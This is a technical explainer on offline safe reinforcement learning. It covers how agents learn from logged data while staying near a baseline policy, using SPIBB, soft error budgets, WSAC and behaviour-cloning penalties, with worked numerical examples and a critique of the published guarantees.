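# Safe action selection near a baseline policy in offline reinforcement learning

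## Background: learning from logged data under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. The agent usually learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, entirely from a fixed dataset of decisions made by people or other programs and the outcomes of those decisions. This setting suits driving, medicine and industrial control, where logs are plentiful and a bad experiment can injure someone. However, the agent cannot check its estimates for actions that the log does not contain. One family of methods deals with this by keeping the agent near a policy with an acceptable record and departing from that policy only where learned estimates of reward and safety both favour doing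 so.

### States, actions and return

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides logs of 1,000 simulated drives for each of nine tasks in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with up to 1,000 time steps per drive. To vary the logs, Liu and colleagues used scripted drivers with different levels of aggressiveness. At each step, the state s is a list of 261 numbers describing the car's situation, and the action a is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The simulator then returns a reward r, a safety cost c if the car collides, leaves the road or speeds, and the next state s′. A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions.

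The return of a drive is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on cost to this picture. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The problem is then to choose the policy π that solves

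maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything random (the starting state, the traffic, the policy's own choices) and d is the cost limit. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discount both sums in this way. Liu and colleagues add up the raw costs instead. The difference is larger than it looks: at γ = 0.99 a collision at step 300 contributes only 0.05 to the discounted total, so a policy can meet a discounted limit and badly break an undiscounted one with the same number on it.

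*DiDrive* (2026), an offline learning method for driving, includes a penalty of −100 for a collision in the reward. This fixes the weight of a collision in advance, so a collision is acceptable if it gains more than 100 points for speed and lane-keeping. Keeping cost separate from reward lets a designer set a limit on cost and leave training to determine how heavily to weigh it against reward.

### The critics

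A critic is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that estimates the long-run consequences of an action. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. For each logged transition (s, a, r, c, s′), training pulls the two estimates toward these Bellman targets:

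- reward target: r + γ Q_r(s′, a′)
- cost target: c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. If the episode ended at s′, the second term drops out. Each target combines one observed number with the critic's own estimate for the next step, which is called bootstrapping. Offline learning goes wrong because of a′ and its estimate, the only parts of the targets that don't come from the log.

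Some methods use a feasibility critic Q_h, which tracks the worst violation ahead where Q_c tracks the sum. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give each state a score h(s), equal to −1 if it carries no cost and 25 if it does. The exact function behind Q_h(s, a) is the highest score the agent will meet after action a, provided it acts as well as possible from then on. A value of zero or less means that the agent can still avoid every violation. They train the critic on the target

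(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′))

where V_h(s′) approximates the lowest Q_h among the logged actions at s′. Because the target takes a maximum, one future collision and fifty come to nearly the same thing.

### Why a greedy policy fails offline

The obvious way to use a reward critic is to take the action with the highest Q_r in each state. Suppose the car is behind a slow truck and can follow it, brake, or pass on the hard shoulder. The logged drivers followed 400 times, braked 90 times and never used the shoulder. Assume both critics are exact for following and braking. For the shoulder, the reward estimate is equally likely to be 9 too high or 9 too low, and the cost estimate is independently equally likely to be 25 too high or 25 too low.

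| Action | Times in log | True Q_r | Estimated Q_r | True Q_c | Estimated Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the truck | 400 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake | 90 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass on the shoulder | 0 | 4 | 13 or −5 | 30 | 5 or 55 |

The estimates for the shoulder are right on average, but the greedy policy still loses reward. In half of all training runs, the shoulder's reward estimate is 13, so the policy takes the shoulder and earns 4 instead of the 10 it would have earned by following the truck. In the other half, the estimate is −5, so the policy follows the truck and the error does no harm. The policy therefore earns 7 on average, while the critic's average prediction is 11.5. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the general rule. By Jensen's inequality, the highest of several noisy estimates is on average at least as large as the highest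 true value, even when each estimate is unbiased. The noise can be much greater where data are scarce, so the maximum tends to fall on the actions with the least data.

A cost check reduces this problem but does not remove it. With a limit of 10 and no cost yet incurred, the check blocks the shoulder when its estimated cost is 55 and allows it when the estimate is 5. If the errors in the reward and cost estimates are independent, the car now takes the shoulder in a quarter of runs instead of half. But a real controller chooses from a continuum of actions, not three. Given ten unlogged actions like the shoulder, each with its own independent errors, at least one would appear to have both a high reward and a cost within the limit in 94% of runs. This is the basic reason to limit how far the agent may search, as well as checking the actions it finds.

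The error also spreads backwards. For a logged transition that leads into the truck state with a reward of 1, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, but the inflated estimate raises it to 1 + 0.99 × 13 = 13.87. The critic then overestimates the earlier action too, even if the log covers that action well.

An agent that could drive would try the shoulder, receive a reward of 4 and revise its estimate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that classical reinforcement learning tolerates optimism about untried actions for this reason. An offline agent has only the logged data, so it cannot correct its estimates this way.

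Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. The log may contain no actions similar to the one being evaluated. When outcomes are partly random, the log may contain too few of them to reflect their true probabilities. Training also weights each action by how often it occurs in the log, so the critic fits worst on actions that the new policy takes but the old one did not.

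Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network against a critic. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same data, but only one of them acted in the simulator to generate that data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the learner received a million transitions from a trained expert. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The expert result is more instructive because it rules out poor demonstrations as the cause. Expert data contains very little about what bad actions lead to, so the critic's value estimates for those actions depend on how its network extrapolates.

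Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) tested an offline driving method on the nuPlan benchmark and on a real truck. In *Beyond Policy Support*, they argue that a manoeuvre can be common in the logs but rare in combination with what the surrounding cars were doing. Keeping the car's own actions close to the logged ones does not catch these rare combinations.

### Behaviour policy and baseline policy

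The behaviour policy is the one that produced the log, and the baseline policy is the one the learner stays near. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, treat the two as the same and assume that the learner has access to it, which is reasonable when a company wants to improve a dialogue system it already runs. In most work on offline safety, however, the behaviour policy is unknown and is often a mixture of policies. Keswani and colleagues assume a log that contains both safe and unsafe trajectories, so a learner that stays close to the mixture also stays close to the unsafe policies in it.

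Some methods build a better baseline from the log. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discard every trajectory with a total cost above 10, keep the 20% of the remaining trajectories with the highest return, and train a policy to imitate the actions in them (behaviour cloning).

Filtering the data by outcome destroys the evidence that a baseline of this sort is safe, though people then describe it as known to be safe. If a single fixed policy had produced 1,000 drives without a violation, that would be decent evidence of safety. Its true violation rate could still be around 0.3% per drive, since a policy with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a violation. But if a driver crashes in a fifth of all drives purely because of what other cars do, a policy cloned from only the crash-free drives will also crash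 in a fifth of its drives, although its training data contain no crashes. Liu and colleagues see this kind of luck in their own data. In some navigation tasks, the random starting layout leaves a clear path to the goal, and the log then shows a high reward and low safety cost that owe little to skill.

They also tested a policy cloned only from trajectories within the cost limit. It stayed under the limit on eight of the nine MetaDrive tasks. On the ninth, which had hard roads and sparse traffic, its average cost was 3.25 times the limit. One failure in nine tasks does not rule out the approach, but a baseline cloned from safe trajectories still needs to be tested, because safe training data do not guarantee a safe policy.

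A log with fewer unsafe samples is better for imitation but provides less information about which actions are unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies datasets with no unsafe samples. A cost critic could fit such data perfectly by predicting zero cost for every action. The method therefore needs a description of the constraint from outside the log, and can optionally use up to 100 unsafe transitions.

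### Three meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", and it has at least three meanings in the literature on logged data.

In work on safe policy improvement, a new policy is safe if, with high probability, its return is no more than a small margin below the baseline's. This matters in fields such as crop management and clinical tests, where results take years and a bad update can't be reversed quickly. Laroche and colleagues meet this condition by copying the baseline wherever the log holds too few examples of an action. The definition doesn't include cost, so a policy that improves on a reckless baseline can count as safe while being just as reckless. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds a limit d on expected cost to the improvement problem.

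Most offline safety methods aim to keep average cost under a limit, which is the constraint in the decision process defined above. Many use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on cost that training raises when the policy is over the limit and lowers when it is under. Chemingui and colleagues, for instance, alternate between running an ordinary offline algorithm on the combined reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d) and updating λ. Policies that behave very differently can satisfy the same limit on average cost. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 10, a car that speeds for ten steps on every drive complies, and so does one that is safe on 99 drives and unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the hundredth.

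Methods built on reachability analysis aim to satisfy the safety constraint at every step. Reachability analysis works out the states from which an agent can stay safe indefinitely. Examples are FISOR and two later methods that draw on it, one by Keswani and colleagues and one by Wang and Zhang. From a state where every policy eventually violates the constraint, Keswani and colleagues train for the smallest violation instead. Requiring safety at every step can reduce reward. Chemingui and colleagues observe that FISOR stays safe under tight limits but earns low reward.

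A small enough limit on average cost also limits the probability of any violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint and use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 10 expected unsafe steps therefore does not constrain that probability, while a limit of 0.01 keeps it at or below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this bound into the cost. For a tolerated probability δ and an episode of T + 1 states, each unsafe state has cost 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state has cost −δ/(T + 1). The undiscounted total is the number of unsafe states minus δ, so an expected total of zero or less keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. This condition is sufficient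 but not necessary, and with discounting it holds only approximately. With nonnegative costs, the average-cost and no-violation meanings coincide at d = 0, because the average can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

Wang and Zhang write their objective in that form, with expected cost equal to zero, but their benchmark experiments count a policy as safe if its average cost is at most 10. The method passes every task by that measure. Its average cost on the MetaDrive tasks is 3% of the limit, or about 0.3 per drive, which is very low but not zero. Much of the field has this mismatch between training objective and test, and a claim that a policy "satisfies the constraints" usually means that its average cost is within the limit.

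### The working parts

A method that acts near a baseline has four parts: a pull toward the baseline, critics, a source of candidate actions, and a rule for selecting one of them. Wang and Zhang's method has a simple version of each. The cloned policy supplies the pull, since its mean action is the default in every state. One critic estimates whether an action keeps the car in states from which it can remain safe, and a cost critic estimates future cost. If the first critic scores the default action at 0.99 or higher, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent forms ten candidates, the default and nine randomly perturbed copies of it, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

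This design has no reward critic, so it can improve on the logged drivers' return only through the choice of trajectories to imitate. By contrast, BCQ, the algorithm from Fujimoto and colleagues, uses a reward critic but ignores cost. A generative model trained on the log proposes actions, a small network perturbs them within a narrow range, and the critic picks the best. Keswani and colleagues use both reward and cost information. They sample candidates from a generative model, narrow the sampling in states that appear close to a violation, and filter the results with a reward critic and a feasibility critic.

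## Reverting to the baseline where data are scarce

Methods that copy the baseline where data are scarce aim at safe policy improvement. Formally, they should return a policy π such that

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ

Here J is the expected discounted return in the real environment, π_b is the baseline policy, ζ is the margin and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, at most one log in twenty should lead to a policy whose expected return is more than ζ below the baseline's.

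A direct approach is to consider every model of the environment that fits the log reasonably well and choose the policy whose worst-case advantage over the baseline is largest. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a short proof that this policy is never worse than the baseline, as long as the true environment is among the models. The baseline is itself one of the candidate policies and has zero advantage over itself in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. Finding that policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases in a reasonable time.

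### SPIBB step by step

Laroche and colleagues replaced this search with a rule about counts. Their algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), needs a finite list of states and actions and the baseline's action probabilities. It runs as follows:

1. Count n(s, a), the number of times the log contains action a in state s.
2. Mark the pair (s, a) as rare if n(s, a) is below a threshold m.
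3. Build a model of the environment from the log, with observed frequencies as transition probabilities and observed averages as rewards.
4. In each state, give every rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
5. Give all the remaining probability to the well-counted action with the highest estimated value.
6. Re-estimate the values in the model under the new policy, and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

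The "bootstrapping" in the name refers to step 4 and has nothing to do with the bootstrapping in Bellman targets.

Suppose that in some state the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the threshold is 10. The log contains A 40 times, B 3 times and C 25 times. (If the baseline had collected this log itself, B would have appeared about 20 times in 68 visits, so assume that another policy did.)

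| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | SPIBB | Capped variant | Capped variant if B's value is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A greedy policy would always take B, based on only three examples. SPIBB keeps B's probability at 0.3 and moves the other 0.7 to C, the better of the two actions with enough data. The estimated value of the state rises from 1.68 under the baseline to 1.88. In the earlier driving example, if the baseline never uses the hard shoulder, SPIBB keeps its probability at zero, however high its estimated value.

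Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can take rare actions less often than the baseline does, but not more often. When B's estimated value is 3.0, the two versions give the same policy. If the estimate is 0.5, SPIBB still takes B 30% of the time, while the variant always takes C. Avoiding B seems sensible, but it means acting on an estimate from three examples, and the proof of safety no longer applies.

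The same policy can come from a critic instead of an explicit model. The Bellman target becomes

r + γ [ Σ_rare π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) + p · max_common Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the rare actions in s′, the maximum runs over the well-counted ones, and p is the baseline's total probability for the well-counted ones. If s′ is the state in the table, the bracket is 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.88, where an ordinary greedy target would use 3.0. An inflated estimate for B still leaks into the values of earlier states, but only with the weight that the baseline gives to B.

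### What the theorem guarantees

Laroche and colleagues proved that SPIBB's policy meets the condition for safe improvement with the margin

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/m) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b))

V_max is a known upper limit on the size of any return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Ĵ is the expected return in the model built from the log. The first term allows for errors in that model. The bracket at the end is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets those errors. Because m is under a square root, halving the first term takes four times as many examples of each pair. A higher threshold also marks more pairs as rare, leaving less room to improve. If every pair is rare, the algorithm returns the baseline, which is safe but offers no improvement.

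In practice the first term is very large. In a grid world with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, it is about 128 at m = 20, a threshold that Laroche and colleagues used in their experiments. The bound is therefore far above 1, the most that any policy can lose in this problem. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 33 million examples of every pair that the algorithm is free to change.

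*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports the same difficulty on Wet Chicken, a small benchmark with 25 states and five actions. A boat receives more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall, and starts again if it goes over. The optimal policy scores 43.1 and a random policy scores 20.7. To guarantee a loss of no more than 8 points, SPIBB needs a threshold of about two million visits per state-action pair. (The paper prints 1,832,114, but its stated inputs give 2.07 million.) The threshold that performed best in tuning was 7.

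Much of the excess comes from the factor 2^|S|, which allows for the possibility that any action may lead to any state. Its logarithm, and therefore the required count, grows in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) replace an action that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-way branches. At the first branch, the agent either lands in state 1 or moves on to the second, where it either lands in state 2 or moves on again, and so forth. Each branch has only two outcomes, so 2^|S| shrinks to 2². The chain adds states, but the bound depends on their number only logarithmically. The chain is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged.

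The required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of states, which helps most in large problems. By a rough calculation, with 750 states and 25 actions, the logarithm in the formula falls from about 530 to about 25. In the 25-state grid it falls only by about half, so the requirement is still more than 15 million examples per state-action pair. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the required count, which is 400 at γ = 0.95, is unchanged.

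High-confidence policy improvement is an older family of methods whose guarantee doesn't require a model. These methods weight each logged trajectory by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old one, then compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return. They work with infinitely many states, but the weights multiply along the trajectory. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each logged action, a trajectory of 100 steps gets a weight of about 14,000, and the estimate depends on a handful of trajectories. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

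### Evidence from small worlds

Because these bounds are so loose, the case for SPIBB rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues began with a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 random logs for each setting, trained a policy on each log with every method, and reported the mean score and the mean over the worst 1% of runs. The mean over the worst runs matters more here because a user gets one log and can't average over many.

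Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with large logs. This happened because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large log may contain them only once or twice. The capped variant stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs. SPIBB itself did too, except that it sometimes fell slightly below the baseline when the threshold was low and the log held only ten trajectories.

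The strongest competing method on average was reward-adjusted learning (RaMDP), which subtracts κ/√n(s, a) from the reward of each action to make rare actions less attractive. It worked very well at κ = 0.003, but at 0.002 and below it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 0.004 and above the agent did not pursue the goal. An offline learner has no simulator for tuning κ, so SPIBB has the advantage of working well with different thresholds.

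The theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used a uniformly random policy to collect it instead, both versions of SPIBB still beat their competitors, though neither was completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. SPIBB proper now did slightly better than the capped variant. They suggest, plausibly, that a decent baseline chooses mostly good actions, and that the capped variant benefits from this bias only when the baseline also collected the data.

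A second set of experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes per action. The best method depended on the quality of the baseline. When the baseline's performance was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal, almost any change was an improvement, and ordinary reinforcement learning and RaMDP outperformed SPIBB, which was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way there, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Copying the baseline therefore helps when the baseline is good and the log is small, but lowers performance when the baseline is poor.

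### An error budget instead of a threshold

A hard threshold treats an action with nine examples like one with none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. Each action has an error e(s, a) that shrinks as 1/√n(s, a), and in every state the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

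The soft version lets probability move to or from any action, but a shift counts more towards the limit ε when the action is rare in the data. In the example above, suppose B's value is 3.0, e is exactly 1/√n, and ε = 0.1. The errors for A, B and C are then 0.16, 0.58 and 0.20. Each unit of probability shifted from A to B counts 0.74 towards the limit and gains 2.0, while each unit shifted from A to C counts 0.36 and gains 0.4. The best choice is to move 0.136 from A to B, which gives probabilities of 0.364, 0.436 and 0.2 for A, B and C. SPIBB would never raise B above 0.3.

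Nadjahi and colleagues offered two guarantees. Under the first, a policy within the budget loses at most εV_max/(1 − γ), provided that in every state the average estimated value of its actions is at least as high as that of the baseline's. Their full algorithm doesn't check this condition, so for the general case they assumed that the average uncertainty about the next state and action is at most κ times the uncertainty about the current pair, where κ is a constant below 1/γ.

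Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases, which invalidates the proof that the full algorithm is safe. Suppose an action occurs 100 times in the log and leads to two states equally often, each reachable only this way. Each state then has about 50 visits, so the uncertainty there is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large, but with γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. In tests on the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption everywhere for any discount factor above 0.6.

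They also repaired the other guarantee. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on the error of an average of independent numbers, to values computed from a model, which are not such averages. The corrected algorithm compares its policy with the baseline using the average return observed after each action, and checks at every state that the comparison is favourable.

Its bound held in all 10,000 runs on Wet Chicken, but it is weak. With a baseline that scores 29.5, a budget of ε = 0.01 guarantees a score of 21.5, barely better than random play. With a million logged steps, the worst 1% of policies averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error formula that accounts for the variance of the returns. DUIPI, a method that estimates the variance of each value and avoids uncertain actions, reached 38.0 with a bound of 37.6, but that bound assumes the values are normally distributed and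 ignores correlations between them.

SPIBB methods without a proven guarantee usually outperform those with one. In tests by Scholl and colleagues, the best SPIBB method was a soft variant that has no guarantee and counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget. Compared with methods such as RaMDP that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, the SPIBB methods generally had lower average scores but better worst cases when data were scarce.

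### When nobody knows the baseline

SPIBB has to know the probabilities that it copies, and a log of doctors' decisions doesn't contain them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them by the share of visits to a state in which the log shows each action. With a fresh failure probability δ′, the margin grows by

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2k))

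where R_max is the largest possible reward and k is the number of logged trajectories. The total chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. No choice of threshold reduces this term, and none should: otherwise one could take an empty log, declare that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-optimal performance. The count that matters is trajectories, since a million steps from five drives are still five drives. For the 25-state grid, getting this term down to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories.

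The proof also assumes that the estimated baseline generated the log, although the estimate was fitted to the log afterwards. Simão and colleagues argue for this step informally, and it is the part of the proof that most needs checking.

A test of the idea used a simulated helicopter with continuous position and velocity and nine possible thrusts. A neural network learned to imitate the logged actions, and SPIBB used that network as its baseline. The true baseline scores 2.27 on average. The table shows how often the trained policy beat that score over 1,000 logs, with its mean score in brackets.

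| Method | Baseline supplied | 3,000 logged steps | 10,000 logged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True | 92.8% (2.85) | 99.2% (3.34) |
| SPIBB | Imitation | 58.2% (2.29) | 97.3% (2.97) |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 99.0% (2.99) | 100% (3.54) |
| Soft-SPIBB | Imitation | 76.0% (2.48) | 99.6% (3.30) |
| Double-DQN, ordinary deep reinforcement learning | None | 0.1% (−0.77) | 7.6% (0.25) |

With 10,000 steps, the imitation alone scored only 1.88, but SPIBB built on it beat the true baseline almost every time. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB failed to beat the baseline on two in five logs. That is far better than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, but it doesn't meet the standard of improving on the baseline with high probability. The weaker rows apply to most offline safety methods, because they also have to estimate their baseline.

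### Adding costs

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends safe improvement from return to cost. It requires the new policy to be no more than ζ worse than the baseline on each of several objectives, and treats safety costs as negative rewards. The user supplies weights for the objectives. In each state, the algorithm maximises the weighted value within the Soft-SPIBB budget while keeping the estimated advantage over the baseline non-negative for each objective. The error grows slowly with the number of objectives, as the square root of its logarithm. The loss bound has the same form as the Soft-SPIBB bound that Scholl and colleagues later corrected, so it probably needs the same correction.

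Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with pits, where a failure meant reaching the goal more slowly than the baseline or stepping into more pits. They set the accepted failure rate at 10%. Optimising the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data it had. Adding the advantage conditions without the budget worked only on large logs. With the conditions and a small enough budget, failures stayed below 10% at every log size from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. The advantage conditions depend on estimates, and the budget keeps the policy where those estimates are useful.

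They also applied the method to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, grouped into 750 states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. Survival earned +100 and death −100, and a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data incurred a penalty of 10. The clinicians' own policy had a survival return of 64.8 and a rare-treatment penalty of 13.6. An unconstrained policy that aimed only at survival had an estimated return of 97.7 but a penalty of 27.6, so its apparent success came partly from treatments that doctors had hardly tried. The constrained policy stayed close to the clinicians' results, at 66.1 and 13.4. When the user weighted both objectives equally, it reached 86.8 with a penalty of 2.5. All these figures are estimates from the records, since nobody treated patients with the learned policies, and 97.7 out of 100 is a suspiciously high estimate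 for sepsis.

A policy with a guarantee relative to the baseline can still exceed a cost limit d. To check the limit, Satija and colleagues describe taking the baseline's cost, subtracting the new policy's estimated reduction in cost, and adding the error term. The algorithm certifies the new policy only if the total is at most d, and otherwise reports that it has found no solution. It will usually find none when the baseline is unsafe and the error term is loose.

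Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped counts altogether. Their algorithm, WSAC, sets a policy against two critics. Among the functions that fit the log well, training picks the reward critic that puts the policy in the worst light compared with a reference policy, and the cost critic that makes it look most dangerous by the same comparison. The policy then maximises

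relative reward − λ · max(0, relative cost)

with a large fixed λ. The reference policy scores exactly zero here whatever the critics are, because its relative reward and relative cost are both zero. A policy with a positive score must therefore look better than the reference even to hostile critics. This is the worst-case argument from the start of this section again, with critics in place of models.

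WSAC's theorem states that the reward shortfall and the excess cost, both relative to the reference policy, shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the log's size. Some error remains from imperfect optimisation and from critics that can't represent the true values, and the cost bound has an extra term V_max/λ. The main advance is in what the log must cover. Earlier guarantees for offline learning with a cost limit needed data on the states and actions of every candidate policy, including all the dangerous ones. WSAC needs coverage only of the reference, which Wei and colleagues measure by

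C = √(E_log[(d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a))²])

where d_π is how often the reference policy visits a pair and μ is how often the log contains it. If the reference spends 10% of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up 1% of the log, and the rest matches, C is about 1.35, which is harmless. If the log never contains the manoeuvre, C is infinite and the theorem is silent. For the behaviour policy itself, the ratio is 1 everywhere and C = 1.

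Wei and colleagues describe WSAC as producing a safely improved policy even when the behaviour policy is unsafe, and it did so in a small simulated problem with a cost limit of 0.1. However, their theorem only bounds the new policy's cost by the reference policy's cost plus a small error. If the reference is a behaviour policy with a cost of 0.3, the theorem guarantees a cost of at most roughly 0.3. To get a guarantee near 0.1, the user must supply a different reference that is already safe and that the logged data cover. WSAC may well do better than its guarantee, but the evidence for that is experimental.

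In tests on four simulated control tasks, WSAC was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all four. On two of them, it earned about half the reward of plain imitation of the logged data (0.13 against 0.26, and 0.07 against 0.13). The neural-network version used in the tests only approximates the algorithm in the theorem, which assumes a finite set of actions, while these tasks have continuous ones.

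### Why counts fail for continuous actions

A car's steering is a real number, so a value of 0.1372 logged in some state almost certainly doesn't appear in that state again. Nearly every state-action pair in the log therefore has a count of one, and every pair outside the log has a count of zero. Any threshold above one marks nearly all of these pairs as rare, and SPIBB then returns the baseline. Copying the baseline's probability for a rare action also becomes meaningless, because a continuous policy has only a density and gives each individual action a probability of zero.

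Dividing the state's numbers into bins doesn't make the method workable. The MetaDrive logs described earlier have at most a million steps per task, and each state consists of 261 numbers. Splitting each number into just two bins produces about 10⁷⁸ cells, almost all of them empty.

The helicopter experiments got around the problem for states by using pseudo-counts. A logged example counts fully if its state is identical to the current one, less if the state is some distance away, and not at all beyond a set radius. An example with a different action always counts as zero, which is workable with only nine possible thrusts. Extending the method to continuous actions would require a rule for how close two actions must be for data on one to be evidence about the other. On an empty road, steering at 0.10 and at 0.12 has the same effect, but beside a barrier one of them may cause a collision.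 The right radius depends on how quickly reward and cost change with the action, which the critics are supposed to estimate.

The proofs also do not cover this case, because they assume that the logged outcomes of a state-action pair are repeated draws from one distribution, which is not true of outcomes borrowed from neighbouring actions. Scholl and colleagues note that the work on continuous problems has no theoretical safety guarantees, and Simão and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work. Methods for steering and acceleration therefore usually do not use counts, and instead penalise the policy during training for moving away from the logged actions.

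## Penalising distance from logged actions during training

Methods for continuous actions have no usable counts, so they need another measure of how far the new policy is from the logged behaviour. They can then limit that distance or add it to the training loss as a penalty.

### Divergence limits and imitation terms

Keswani and colleagues add a distance limit to the usual constrained problem:

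maximise E[V_r(s)] subject to E[V_c(s)] ≤ d and D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε

V_r and V_c are the expected discounted reward and cost from a starting state, and π_β is the behaviour policy. D is a divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(π‖π_β) = E[log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s)], averaged over actions a drawn from π

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_β) is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π takes actions that π_β never takes. For two normal distributions with the same variance, it is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. If logged steering in some state has a standard deviation of 0.1, a limit of ε = 0.02 on the divergence lets the average steering move up to 0.02 from the logged average. In a state where the logged drivers varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the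 same limit allows a move of up to 0.1.

A simpler penalty uses the logged actions directly. Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu introduced it in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as a single change to TD3, an existing algorithm that trains a policy network against a pair of critics. Their version, TD3+BC, minimises

‖π(s) − a‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, π(s))

averaged over the logged pairs (s, a). The first term is behaviour cloning and the second favours actions with a high estimated reward. This one extra term was enough to match the best offline algorithms of the time, and later safety methods have built on it. The weight λ_r needs care, however. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the success of such constraints depends on scaling them properly, which has usually meant tuning them for each dataset.

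Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the log too, but gives better actions more weight. It maximises

E[exp(A(s, a)/τ) · log π(a|s)]

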